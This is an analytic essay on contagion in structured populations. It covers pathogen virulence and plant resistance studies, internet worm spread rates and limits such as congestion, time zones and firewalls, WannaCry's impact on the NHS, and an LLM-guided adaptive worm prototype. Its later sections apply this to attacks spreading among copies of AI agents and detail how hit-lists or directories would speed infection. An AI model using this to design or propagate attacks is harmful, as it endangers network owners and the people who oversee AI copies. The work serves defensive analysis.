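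In *‘Small worlds’ and the evolution of virulence*, Boots and Sasaki (1999) found that more local infection led to the evolution of lower virulence in their model. Hosts live on a grid and reproduce only into neighbouring sites, but some fraction of infections can land anywhere. As that fraction increased from zero, virulence rose moderately at first and then much faster beyond a critical level. When every infection could land anywhere, virulence evolved to the same level as in a well-mixed model. Boots and Sasaki suggested that this could help explain why diseases carried by insects or water are generally more virulent than those that spread by direct contact.

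Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2006) tested the idea on *E. coli* bacteria and T4, a virus that kills them. The wells of laboratory plates served as patches, and a robot moved small samples between them. In one treatment it moved samples only between nearby wells, and in another it could move them between any wells. "Prudent" viruses dominated when movement was local, while "rapacious" ones evolved when it was unrestricted. Rapacious viruses displaced prudent ones when the two shared a well, even though prudent viruses were more productive on their own. A follow-up, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, traces the rapacious behaviour to mutations in a single gene. The experiment is strong evidence for the theory because the treatments differed only in how the organisms moved.

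In *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006) asked how much long-distance movement such a balance can tolerate. In their model, each site on a grid is empty or holds a healthy or infected host. At each step, a healthy host spreads into each empty neighbouring site with probability g, and an infected host dies with probability v. The pathogen infects neighbouring hosts with a probability that can mutate up or down. In a well-mixed version, more infectious strains always win, and for most settings they then run out of hosts and die out. On the grid, such strains keep appearing but die out locally, and infectiousness settles at a level that the hosts can sustain.

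Rauch and Bar-Yam then moved a fraction p of the links to random sites, much as Watts and Strogatz had done with their ring, and checked whether host and pathogen survived together for 100,000 generations. Coexistence gave way to extinction at a sharp threshold of p. When v was 0.2, the threshold was 45 percent for fast-breeding hosts (g = 0.2) but only 0.1 percent for slow-breeding ones (g = 0.05). The most fragile combination had a threshold of one link in 10,000, while the most robust one survived any amount of mixing. Larger clusters of hosts made the system more fragile, because an aggressive strain had more time to jump elsewhere before it ran out of hosts. Making the clusters four times as large cut the threshold to about an eighth.

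A few shortcuts can therefore speed up a single outbreak without upsetting the long-term balance. But because the threshold is sharp, a population that has survived some mixing may not survive slightly more. Rauch and Bar-Yam apply this warning to human travel and new diseases such as SARS. This is a large extrapolation, because in their model infected hosts never recover and hosts don't evolve resistance.

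Limited dispersal leads to higher virulence in some cases, as *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* points out. According to *Are parasites "prudent" in space?*, the outcome depends on how hosts reproduce and die, and two models that give the same result for a well-mixed population can give different results when infection is local.

Experimental evidence also counts against a general rule. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* describes an experiment that grew another bacterial virus in 24 sets of 12 wells for about 20 generations, with enough viruses added that several would infect the same bacterium. Earlier work with these viruses had found that fast killers compete better inside a shared cell but are worse at reaching new hosts. As the title indicates, fast killers can win even when the population is divided into patches.

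### When isolation makes hosts more vulnerable

In the Åland Islands of south-western Finland, ribwort plantain, a common meadow plant, grows in about 4,000 separate populations across 50 by 70 kilometres. A powdery mildew infects 2 to 16 percent of these populations each year. Each winter, 20 to 90 percent of the mildew populations die out, and spores from the survivors start new outbreaks the next summer. If isolation only protected hosts, the most remote plants should do best.

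Höckerstedt, Numminen and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially structured eco-evolutionary dynamics in a host-pathogen interaction*, found the opposite. They scored each population's connectivity by adding up all the other populations, giving more weight to those that were large or nearby. They used 24,042 field observations from 2001 to 2008 to compare population growth after years with and without mildew, accounting for drought and rainfall. Infection reduced growth overall, and reduced it most in isolated populations. The estimates are fairly uncertain because infections were rare.

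They also tested resistance directly. They grew 190 plants from seeds collected in 19 populations, ten from each, and brushed spores from four strains of mildew onto separate leaves. A plant may resist any combination of the four strains, so there are 16 possible resistance profiles, and all 16 appeared. The table gives estimates from their statistical models.

| Plant populations | Diversity of resistance (equivalent number of equally common profiles) | Chance that a typical plant resists the first strain |
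|---|---|---|
| Well connected, no infection in 2001–2014 | 6.4 | 62% |
| Well connected, infected in several years | 5.3 | 39% |
| Isolated, infected in several years | 4.5 | 28% |
| Isolated, no infection in 2001–2014 | 2.5 | 10% |

The diversity column comes from the Shannon index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of plants with profile i. A population with e^H equally common profiles would have the same index.

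Höckerstedt and colleagues attribute the pattern to wind-blown pollen, which carries resistance genes between nearby populations. Isolated populations receive few genes from outside, so their resistance depends more on past epidemics, in which susceptible plants die and resistant ones become more common. The isolated populations without recorded infections had neither source of resistance. Isolation may have kept the mildew away from them for years, but it also left them badly prepared for its arrival. Earlier work in Åland had found that mildew was less likely to colonise, or persist in, well-connected populations than isolated ones.

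The evidence comes from only 19 populations, and the researchers inferred the movement of genes from distance without measuring it. The direction of cause is also uncertain in places, since some well-connected populations may have stayed healthy because they were already resistant. In the team's simulations of 69 connected populations, well-connected ones were always more resistant on average, but the full pattern across the four groups appeared most often before the simulations had settled down. The differences in Åland might therefore fade with time.

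The finding is compatible with Papaïx and colleagues' result, because a landscape can be diverse as a whole while each isolated patch is nearly uniform. Papaïx and colleagues counted the varieties of fungus across the whole landscape, where short-distance movement keeps patches different from one another. Höckerstedt and colleagues counted the resistance profiles of plants within each population, where arrivals from outside add variety.

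A little migration can strengthen both hosts and pathogens. In *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*, an experiment on bacteria and their viruses, low rates of migration increased both the bacteria's resistance and the range of bacteria that the viruses could infect. The viruses' gain levelled off at about 1 percent migration, and further migration reduced the bacteria's resistance. Overall, the viruses gained more from migration than the bacteria did.

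The benefit of isolation also depends on the pathogen, and isolation may not help at all against some. In *The relationship between pathogen life‐history traits and metapopulation dynamics*, Van Dijk, Ehrlén and Tack (2022) followed four fungi that infect wood anemones in a Swedish forest, mapping up to 139 patches of plants over four years. Two rust fungi, which survive the winter in the plants' underground stems, were more common in well-connected patches. The other two, which infect new plants mainly through spores, were at least as common in isolated patches.

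Grouping hosts can help a disease at one stage and hinder it at the next. In *The dynamics of disease in a metapopulation*, North and Godfray (2017) extended Levins's model to three kinds of site: empty, occupied by healthy hosts and occupied by infected hosts. They calculated R*, the equivalent of R₀ for sites instead of individual hosts.

North and Godfray modelled a disease that spreads by spores. They chose values that would make R* exactly 1 if distance didn't matter, then made movement local. Hosts that settle close to home form clusters, so spores that land nearby reach more hosts than average, and R* rises above 1. As the disease spreads, however, infected sites end up next to other infected sites, and the spread slows. A disease can therefore establish itself and still fail to spread far. Close-knit groups of copies might likewise make it easier for an attack to start but harder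 for it to spread further.

### Why separation doesn't make identical copies diverse

Dividing a population into patches preserves diversity only if something creates it. The fungus in Papaïx and colleagues' study could mutate, and the landscape had two plant varieties from the start. The Åland plants reproduce sexually, so their offspring inherit different combinations of resistance genes.

Gordo and Campos (2007), in *Patterns of genetic variation in populations of infectious agents*, show how much depends on this source of variety. In their model, each host is a patch that can hold up to N pathogens, and there are D hosts. The mutation rate is μ, and e is the chance that an infected host clears its infection in one time step. If every host has contact with every other, the average number of genetic differences between two pathogens is roughly

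π = 2NDμ(1 − 1/R₀)(R₀ + 1/(2e)) / (N + R₀).

In one example, N is 10, D is 1,000, μ is 0.0004 and e is 0.01. The formula gives about 22 differences when R₀ is 3. This number falls towards 8 as R₀ becomes very large and pathogens move freely between hosts, so partial separation preserves almost three times as much variety as free mixing. But μ multiplies the whole expression, so without mutation π is zero, however many patches there are.

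Software copying is normally exact, so if an operator divides a million copies of one template into a thousand groups, any flaw in the template will be in every group. Separating the groups can delay an attack that exploits the flaw, and some groups may escape, but the survivors differ from the victims only in location. In North and Godfray's model, some healthy sites can stay healthy because infected sites are clustered together, even though all healthy sites remain equally susceptible.

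By contrast, an epidemic can make a varied population more resistant. If 10 percent of plants are resistant and a disease kills half of the others, the resistant share rises to 18 percent, and it will rise again in the next epidemic. If no plants are resistant at the start and no resistant ones appear later, the share stays at zero through every epidemic. Among digital minds, replacing the victims with copies from the same template would only supply the next outbreak with more susceptible hosts.

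Copies might not stay identical, because they accumulate different memories and operators may give them different instructions or retrain some of them. These differences could affect attacks that spread through messages. If only some copies received a warning like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues used, those copies could be far more resistant than the rest. But different memories would not protect copies from a flaw in the software that runs them all, and the differences would last only until somebody reset the copies to the template.

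Attacks can also vary even when their targets are all alike. People rewrite malicious programs, and an idea may change as agents rephrase it. Separate groups of agents could then preserve several versions of an attack, as separate patches preserved several groups of fungus. Fewer versions might last if there were only one kind of host.

Evolved restraint would probably do little to protect copies. In Rauch and Bar-Yam's model, it appears only after aggressive strains have repeatedly run out of hosts and died out, which is too late to limit a first outbreak. A person who designs a worm to spread once has no reason to leave hosts for later. The theory also depends on harmful pathogens destroying the hosts they need, but an attack that takes control of a copy could keep it running and continue to spread from it.

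The Åland plants suggest that separation can also do harm. A group of copies with no connection to the network might miss warnings and software repairs, just as remote plants miss resistance genes. Unlike the plants, the copies could avoid this problem, because an operator could deliver repairs through a different channel from the one copies use to exchange messages.

For identical copies, then, separation mainly helps by slowing an attack and leaving some copies uninfected, and how much this helps depends on whether somebody repairs the flaw before the attack reaches everyone. Suppose an attack starts in one of a thousand groups and each infected group infects one more every day. The attack will have reached eight groups after three days and all thousand after ten. An operator who repairs the template and updates every copy in three days saves 992 groups, but one who takes ten days saves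 none.

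## How fast internet worms spread, and why

Whether a repair arrives in time depends on how fast the attack spreads. For networked machines that share a flaw, the best measurements of that speed come from computer worms. Slammer reached most of its victims in minutes and Code Red in hours, although both found them by trying internet addresses at random. Nearly all of those tries failed, which was the main limit on how fast both worms spread.

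### The random-scanning model

Both worms tried 32-bit addresses, of which there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion. An infected machine picks an address at random and tries to infect whatever is there. Usually it finds no machine, or a machine without the flaw. When an attempt succeeds, the newly infected machine starts picking addresses too.

Zou, Towsley and Gong (2006), in *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies*, derive the speed of such a worm from three quantities: the number of addresses that each infected machine tries per second (η), the number of vulnerable machines (N) and the total number of addresses (Ω). Once I machines have the worm, N − I vulnerable ones remain, so a random try succeeds with a probability of (N − I)/Ω. The infected machines make ηI tries per second between them, which gives

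dI/dt = ηI(N − I)/Ω.

This is the logistic growth of a well-mixed population, with an early growth rate of

r = ηN/Ω.

In other words, the growth rate is the number of tries per second multiplied by the share of addresses that are vulnerable.

Moore and colleagues estimate that each machine infected with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second early in the outbreak, and that at least 75,000 machines were vulnerable. The formula then gives

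r = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.07 per second.

At that rate, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number infected doubles about every 10 seconds. This is close to the measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, especially since the figure of 75,000 vulnerable machines is a minimum. With 100,000, the formula gives 7.4 seconds.

Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Unimpeded, it would have spread from one machine to 90 percent of them in a little over three minutes, but its own traffic filled parts of the network. As a result, its total scanning rate levelled off after about three minutes at just over 55 million scans per second, less than a fifth of what 75,000 machines would have produced at their early rate.

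Code Red had nearly five times as many targets as Slammer but searched for them much more slowly. Moore and Shannon (2001) report in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the worm infected 359,104 machines in about 13 hours on July 19, 2001, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak. Moore, Shannon and claffy observed about 11 probes a second from each infected machine in *Code-Red*.

The table adds a third worm, Witty, which attacked a brand of security software in March 2004. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable to it.

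| Worm | Tries per second by each infected machine | Vulnerable machines | Tries per victim, early on | Doubling time from the formula | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 4,000 | 75,000 | 57,000 | 10 seconds | over 90% within 10 minutes |
| Witty | 970 (at its peak) | 12,000 | 358,000 | 4.3 minutes | most within 45 minutes |
| Code Red | 11 | 359,000 | 12,000 | 13 minutes | 359,000 in about 13 hours |

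The formula also works well for Witty. The worm had infected 160 machines after 30 seconds, and the formula predicts that it would take about 40 minutes from there to reach 90 percent.

The model works less well for Code Red, whose reported doubling time was 37 minutes. This may be because computers normally repeat a connection request that gets no answer, so 11 probes a second would reach fewer than 11 different addresses. The reported figure may also be too long. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the same model to Code Red's traffic and found that each infected machine initially found about 1.8 others per hour. That rate gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, which fits the outbreak better. In logistic growth, new infections peak at rN/4, where r is the initial growth rate and N is the number of vulnerable machines. With a doubling time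 of 37 minutes, Code Red could not have infected more than about 1,700 machines a minute, but the observed peak was over 2,000.

The doubling times usually given for both worms may actually be the times in which the number of infected machines grew 2.7-fold (by a factor of e). Moore and colleagues also estimate that each machine infected with Slammer found about seven others a minute, which gives 8.5 seconds for 2.7-fold growth but only 6 seconds for a doubling. If the usual figures are for 2.7-fold growth, the true doubling times of both worms were about 30 percent shorter, but Slammer still grew about 260 times as fast as Code Red.

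Code Red also offers a rough test of whether a worm grows more slowly when it has fewer targets. It stopped spreading at the end of July 19, as programmed, and started again on August 1, after many owners had repaired their machines. Its growth rate fell from 1.8 per hour in the first outbreak to about 0.7 in the second. Staniford and colleagues infer that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little less than 40 percent of its earlier level. This estimate may overstate the repairs, because the second outbreak still reached about 275,000 addresses within a day, three quarters as many as the first.

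A worm's growth rate r is proportional to N, the number of vulnerable machines, so rare software is safer than common software, but halving N only halves r. Moore and colleagues calculated after Slammer that a similar worm could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour. Soon afterwards, the Witty worm did spread rapidly through a small population.

### Why Slammer searched faster than Code Red

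Before Code Red could infect a machine, it had to open a connection by sending a request and waiting for a reply. Most requests to random addresses got no reply, so the worm waited until the attempt timed out. Each infected machine made about 100 attempts at once, so a rate of 11 a second suggests that the average attempt lasted about nine seconds. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues call such a worm *latency-limited*, because delay limits how fast it spreads. A faster internet connection would have made little difference, since the machine spent most of its time waiting. More simultaneous attempts would have helped, but an operating system can handle only a limited number.

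Slammer's whole attack fitted into a single small packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. This made the worm *bandwidth-limited*. The fastest infected machine the researchers observed tried 26,000 addresses a second. Slammer searched several hundred times as fast as Code Red, but it had only about a fifth as many targets, which cancelled part of that advantage.

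Later worms have not always been faster. Mirai, which infected cameras, routers and other household devices in 2016, doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. At that rate it would grow from one device to 65,000 in about 20 hours, and Mirai did pass 65,000 on its first day. A worm's speed depends more on how it contacts other machines and how many vulnerable ones it can reach than on when it was released.

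### Why location hardly mattered

Both worms picked addresses at random, so neither had to spread from one place to neighboring places as the Black Death did. Moore and Shannon concluded from Code Red that geographical boundaries were "meaningless" against such an attack.

The time data took to travel between machines also had little effect on how fast Slammer spread. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) puts the average one-way delay between two machines on the internet at 103 milliseconds, a little over 1 percent of Slammer's doubling time. Distance sets a minimum delay, since light in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the world. That delay could noticeably slow only an attack that spread far faster than Slammer.

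The victims' locations also suggest that the starting point was unimportant. The United States had 44 percent of the machines infected by Code Red and 43 percent of those infected by Slammer. South Korea had 11 and 12 percent, China 5 and 6 percent, and Taiwan 4 percent both times. The worms attacked different Microsoft products 18 months apart, so the similar shares probably reflect where people ran Microsoft's server software.

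Location still had some effect on how worms spread. Code Red's activity varied with the time of day, presumably because some owners switched their machines off at night. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released in August 2001, mostly tried addresses numerically close to that of the machine it had infected. Zou and colleagues found that a preference for nearby addresses can make a worm faster, because vulnerable machines cluster in some ranges of addresses while other ranges are empty. A disease that spreads between neighbours soon slows as infected hosts keep contacting one another, but each address range is large enough that the worm doesn't quickly run out of new victims. An occasional attempt at a distant address then starts an outbreak in another range, much as a long-distance infection starts a satellite outbreak of a disease.

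### How fast a worm could spread without searching

Slammer made about 57,000 attempts for each machine it infected, even at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine was still uninfected. With a list of those machines' addresses, it could have infected one with each attempt.

Zou and colleagues calculated how much time this would save. They modelled Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 358 tries a minute from each infected one, which reproduces the growth rate of 1.8 per hour. With random scanning, the worm took about 500 minutes to infect nearly all of them. With a complete list of the vulnerable addresses and no other change, it took under 20 seconds. The list reduces Ω in the formula from 4.3 billion to 360,000, which raises the growth rate about 12,000-fold. The total time falls only about 1,500-fold because each new victim in the model takes two seconds to begin infecting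 others, a delay that is negligible over eight hours but significant over 20 seconds.

Coordination between infected machines saves much less time. In another of their models, the machines cooperate perfectly and never try the same address twice. The worm then keeps growing exponentially to the end instead of slowing down as targets run out, but its early growth is no faster, because random scanning rarely repeats an address at that stage. A worm also spends most of its time in the early stage. Growing from one machine to 10,000 takes 13 doublings, and reaching half of Code Red's victims takes only about four more.

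In 2002, when Code Red was the main example of a fast worm, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had already recognised the importance of the early stage of spread. They simulated a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that made 100 tries a second infected nearly all of them in under an hour. One that also started with a list of 10,000 targets and repeated fewer of its own tries needed about 15 minutes. They estimated that a worm with a complete list could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in less than 30 seconds. If each victim infects ten others, seven rounds are enough to reach millions of machines, and they expected each round to take a few seconds.

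The Slammer outbreak the following January confirmed that a worm could spread in minutes. Slammer did this by scanning very fast rather than by starting with a list, so it did not test the 30-second estimate.

In 2004 Staniford, Moore and colleagues wrote that the earlier paper had "grossly over-estimated" the time a worm would need to spread. They simulated an attack on a million machines, using measured internet delays and sending rates from the Witty outbreak. A worm with a complete list of the machines' addresses infected 95 percent of them in 510 milliseconds and 99 percent in 1.2 seconds. If it had to open a connection to each machine first, it took 1.3 seconds to reach 95 percent and 3.3 seconds to reach 99 percent.

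The attack took only half a second because it needed only two steps. The first machine infected several thousand others, and these infected the rest. Crossing the network twice takes about 0.2 seconds on average, and sending the packets took most of the remaining time. A contagion this fast is nearly a common-source attack, since no victim is more than two steps from the attacker.

These speeds are theoretical limits. Nobody had reported such a worm by 2004, and the simulation assumed that the attacker already had the list and a very fast connection to start from. But the simulation was based on measurements of the real internet, and a slightly outdated list would have made little difference. In a two-step attack, if a tenth of the listed machines had since become immune, the worm would still reach about 90 percent of the others.

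The Witty worm may have been a partial test of spreading from a prepared list of targets. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines within ten seconds. They calculated that a single infected machine had essentially no chance of finding so many so quickly by random scanning, and concluded that the attacker had either prepared a list or already controlled those machines. The worm took about 45 minutes to infect the remaining victims.

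*The (wrong) theory*, a 2014 post on the security blog Errata Security, offers a different explanation. Some of the vulnerable machines were monitoring whole blocks of addresses, so the worm could infect them by trying any address in the block. The blogger tested this by tracing which machines had infected which, using fragments of memory that each infected machine unintentionally sent along with the worm. A list of a hundred starting machines should have produced about a hundred separate chains of infection, but the traces led back to only two. This evidence is stronger than Shannon and Moore's calculation, which would not apply to machines that a worm could reach at thousands or millions of addresses.

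Witty started fast because it had to do little searching, either because the attacker had searched in advance or because the first machines it infected were very easy to find. Errata Security estimates that Witty took 1.2 seconds to infect 90 percent of the machines that monitored blocks of 65,536 addresses, 97 seconds for those monitoring 256, and just over six minutes for those monitoring 32.

### Copies that hold one another's addresses

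Machines often store the addresses of other machines they work with. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) points out that a worm can use these addresses instead of scanning for targets. The time it needs to spread then depends on the shortest paths from the first victim to all the others, and the spread can be "incredibly fast" where machines have many such links. The first famous internet worm, released by Robert Morris in 1988, relied on stored addresses because the internet then had too few machines for random guesses to find them.

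A worm can also find targets through a public directory. Weaver and colleagues warned that worms could do this with servers that list all the active hosts of an online game. Zou and colleagues mention a later worm, Santy, that used Google to find websites running the software it attacked.

Instant-messaging networks are probably the closest of these cases to a population of copies, because each user has a contact list and messages arrive almost at once. Staniford, Moore and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Hindocha and Chien that a worm could infect 500,000 machines on such a network in 6 to 157 seconds. The range is wide because the time depends on how many contacts people have and how long each infection takes.

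Copies that work together would also need some way to find one another. If a directory listed every copy and all of them ran the same template, an attack on a flaw in that template could succeed at almost every try. Mixing in other templates would lower the success rate, but even if only one entry in a hundred ran the vulnerable template, attacks on randomly chosen entries would succeed 570 times as often as Slammer's tries did.

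Such a mixture might not stop the attack either. At Slammer's early rate, a machine that stayed infected for an hour would infect about 250 others, which makes R₀ about 250. About 99.6 percent of the vulnerable machines (1 − 1/R₀) would have had to be immune to prevent an outbreak.

Without a directory, an attack that uses the addresses stored by each copy doesn't have to search for targets, but it can spread only through the copies' existing contacts, whereas random scanning can reach any machine that accepts messages from strangers. Suppose that each of a million copies holds the addresses of 100 others, chosen at random, and that each step of the attack takes one second. The attack will reach nearly every copy in three or four seconds. If the copies were instead linked like the million-host grid, the attack would take about 17 minutes to reach them all.

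If copies accept messages only from known contacts, their network could block attacks that spread by random scanning but still be vulnerable to faster ones. A directory that let any copy message any other would remove this protection, and attackers would no longer need to search for targets.

When an attack doesn't need to search for victims, its speed depends much more on how long each victim takes to pass it on. This could be a fraction of a second for an attack that exploits a software flaw, but an idea that spreads by persuasion can be passed on only when a conversation takes place. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver describe a similar worm that travels with ordinary traffic and never contacts new machines itself. They expected it to spread much more slowly than a scanning worm but to be harder to detect, because it wouldn't create an unusual pattern of contacts.

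## What slows attacks on computer networks without anyone planning it

Congested links, firewalls that block outside access to many machines, and people switching their computers off at night can all slow a worm, though some of these limits delay it by only minutes. Firewalls are a security measure, but each owner installs one to protect a single network, and nobody coordinated them to contain an epidemic. The other limits exist for reasons unrelated to security. The random-scanning model leaves out all three, because it treats the internet as a well-mixed population in which an infected machine can reach any vulnerable one at full speed and at any hour.

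### Congestion

At its peak, the Slammer worm generated about 180 gigabits of traffic per second in 404-byte packets. One infected server could send more than its site's internet connection could carry, and many sites lost their connections entirely. *Slammer Worm Dissection* also describes routers and switches that crashed under the load. Newly infected machines had to share bandwidth with those already infected, so they added little to the worm's total traffic.

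A rough calculation suggests that congestion roughly doubled the time Slammer needed to infect 90 percent of its 75,000 victims, from three minutes to six. At 4,000 scans a second each, about 14,000 infected machines were enough to reach the peak of 55 million scans a second. Random scanning at that rate would then find half of the remaining victims every 54 seconds, so getting from 14,000 machines to 90 percent of the victims would take a little under three minutes.

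People reacted much later. Within an hour, many sites were filtering out Slammer's packets, which relieved the network but saved almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. The filtering was also unusually easy because Slammer used a port, or numbered channel, that few important services needed, so operators could close it without much harm. If Slammer had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have caused more damage than the worm did. Operators would face the same problem if an attack travelled over the channel that copied minds used for their work.

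Congestion slows only attacks that generate a lot of traffic. With a complete list of targets, Slammer could have reached all 75,000 machines by sending only 30 megabytes of packets.

### Machines that people switch off

A computer that is off can neither catch a worm nor pass it on. Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006), in *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, measured this effect in botnets, which are large groups of infected computers under an attacker's control. Over six months, they redirected the traffic of about 50 botnets to their own servers. The largest had more than 350,000 machines. Activity in each region rose during the day and fell at night, probably because many people turned off their computers. They call this a sort of "natural quarantine".

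Their model adds one quantity to the standard epidemic equation: α, the share of vulnerable computers in a time zone that are on at a given moment. If N computers were vulnerable at the start, I are now infected, and owners have repaired or disconnected X, then

dI/dt = βα²I(N − I − X) − γαI,

where β is the rate of infection between a pair of machines and γ is the rate at which owners remove infected ones. The first α is squared because both the attacking machine and its target must be on. If half the computers are off, new infections happen at a quarter of the full rate. Removals also slow down, since owners rarely repair a machine that is off, but only by half. The reproduction number, αβN/γ early in the outbreak, therefore falls by half as well. A worm with an R of 1.5 when every computer is on would shrink overnight.

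The direction in which a worm crosses time zones affects how fast it spreads. An infection that reaches a region at nightfall stalls for several hours, while one that arrives in the morning starts to spread at once. Dagon and colleagues point out that a botnet released later can therefore overtake one with a head start. Even then, a delay of a few hours helped defenders, because antivirus companies could often issue an update in less than 12 hours.

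The Slammer worm shows when having computers off at night fails to protect them. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, about half past midnight on the US east coast. The United States still had more victims than any other country, because the worm attacked database software, much of which runs on servers that stay on all night. Even if many of those servers had been off, the outbreak would have been over long before morning, and they would have stayed safe only if their owners repaired them before an infected machine found them the next day.

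### The number of addresses

Slammer and Code Red could find victims by searching at random because the internet's older addressing system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Its successor, IPv6, has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which makes random scanning far slower. If Slammer's 75,000 targets were scattered at random across the IPv6 addresses, the first infected machine would need about 10³⁰ seconds to find another, more than two trillion times the age of the universe.

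Knowing which local network to search wouldn't help a worm much, because a standard one under IPv6 has 2⁶⁴ addresses. Even if 1,000 vulnerable machines were on that network, a worm trying 4,000 random addresses a second would take about 150,000 years on average to find one of them.

This is the largest limit in this section, but it disappears when the attacker doesn't have to guess addresses. Operators often number their machines in predictable ways, and some earlier worms found targets through stored addresses and search engines, which work equally well whether addresses are short or long.

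### WannaCry and the boundaries between organisations

A firewall discards incoming traffic that its owner has not allowed. Private addresses have a similar effect. A home or office router usually shares one public address among many machines, and when an unrequested packet arrives, the router normally has no record of which machine should receive it. Engineers introduced this arrangement largely because public addresses were running short. The result resembles what ecologists call a metapopulation, a set of separate populations with limited movement between them, with each organisation as one population.

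The WannaCry worm, which locked the files on each infected computer and demanded a ransom, spread across such a network in May 2017. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on Friday 12 May, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the attack's effect on England's health service. CleverHans, the website of a computer security laboratory, gives the number of countries as 150. If the worm grew from one machine to 200,000 in about ten hours, it doubled every 34 minutes on average, close to Code Red's pace and far slower than Slammer's. This figure is rough because the attackers may have started with many machines and the count may include later infections.

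English hospitals began to report problems late that morning, and the National Health Service (NHS) declared a major incident at 4 pm. That evening, a security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more computers by registering a web domain. The worm tried to contact this domain before locking a computer and shut down if it got an answer, but nobody had registered it until then. The worm could still reach new machines. This "kill switch" came from the attackers' own design, not the structure of the network, and it worked everywhere at once because every copy of the worm checked the same domain.

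By then WannaCry had infected 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and locked them out of some of their devices. It had also infected 595 general practices. The NHS estimated that it cancelled about 19,500 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Another 46 trusts, more than the number infected, were disrupted without being infected, partly because they had to improvise their isolation on the day. Some had shut down their email or disconnected from the national network as a precaution, and others depended on records held by an infected trust.

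All the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and the health service's technology agency, NHS Digital, had sent warnings on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, which had no patch until after the attack.

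The National Audit Office found that NHS organisations could have guarded against WannaCry by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, even without patching any machines. Once inside, the worm spread through a weakness in the system Windows computers use to share files, and organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst affected. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more people than the median trust. WannaCry also travelled through N3, the broadband network that connected all NHS sites in England, so these separately managed organisations were less isolated from each other than they might have seemed.

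### Did WannaCry reach most vulnerable machines?

WannaCry infected only a small share of the vulnerable GP practices in England, although people sometimes describe it as having infected most of the machines it could. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after the outbreak, 3,486 practices, or 44 percent, had installed the necessary patches. The remaining 4,400 or so must also have lacked the patches on the Friday. Even if all 595 infected practices were in that group, the worm had reached only about 13 percent of it. The share of all vulnerable practices may be lower, since some of those that patched over the weekend had presumably been vulnerable too.

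These figures count practices instead of computers, and some unpatched practices may have had no machine that WannaCry could infect. But the gap is large, and weak security also seems to have been more common than infection among hospitals. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, yet the worm infected only 34 trusts in all of England.

It is harder to say what protected the rest. Firewalls probably saved some of them. GP practices usually close at weekends, so many of their computers were probably off from Friday evening. The kill switch may have mattered more than either. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions, the North and the Midlands and East, and NHS England believes this is partly because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. Between 15 May and mid-September, the authorities identified another 92 organisations whose systems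 had tried to contact the worm's domain. Some may only have been running security checks, but others had probably caught the worm after the switch made it harmless. Because the outbreak ended early, WannaCry's limited reach is weak evidence that the structure of the network would have contained it.

NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry. It could not have done so on a large scale if WannaCry had already found most of the vulnerable machines and forced their owners to patch them. But NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected and used them to enter others, including patched ones, so its success does not show how many unpatched machines were left.

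The WannaCry worm searched the internet for victims, whereas NotPetya searched mainly within the network it had already entered. NotPetya could spread through a company's computers within minutes, but it reached another company only if the two networks were connected or the second company had also installed the corrupted software update that let NotPetya in. Boundaries between organisations therefore reduced the number of victims, but they did little to protect computers inside an affected network. The damage was very uneven between organisations, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion worldwide.

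### Variety, and worms that can adapt to it

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it can infect only machines with the flaws those attacks exploit. WannaCry had no effect on a patched Windows computer, and some worms have even narrower targets. Dagon and colleagues describe an attack that works only on the Polish edition of Windows XP Home. In a varied network, any one flaw may exist on only a small share of machines, which keeps the worm's growth rate low.

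A worm guided by a language model could weaken this protection by examining each machine and choosing an attack to suit it. It could then infect any machine with a weakness that the model could find and use. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), the computer scientist David Lie contrasts earlier worms, which could only follow their designers' instructions, with one that can learn.

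Guan and colleagues built a prototype worm and released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows, and their weaknesses ranged from published software flaws to common mistakes such as default passwords. A worm with a single attack could have taken over only a few of the machines. In 15 runs of seven days each, the prototype took control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The chains of infection were typically five steps long.

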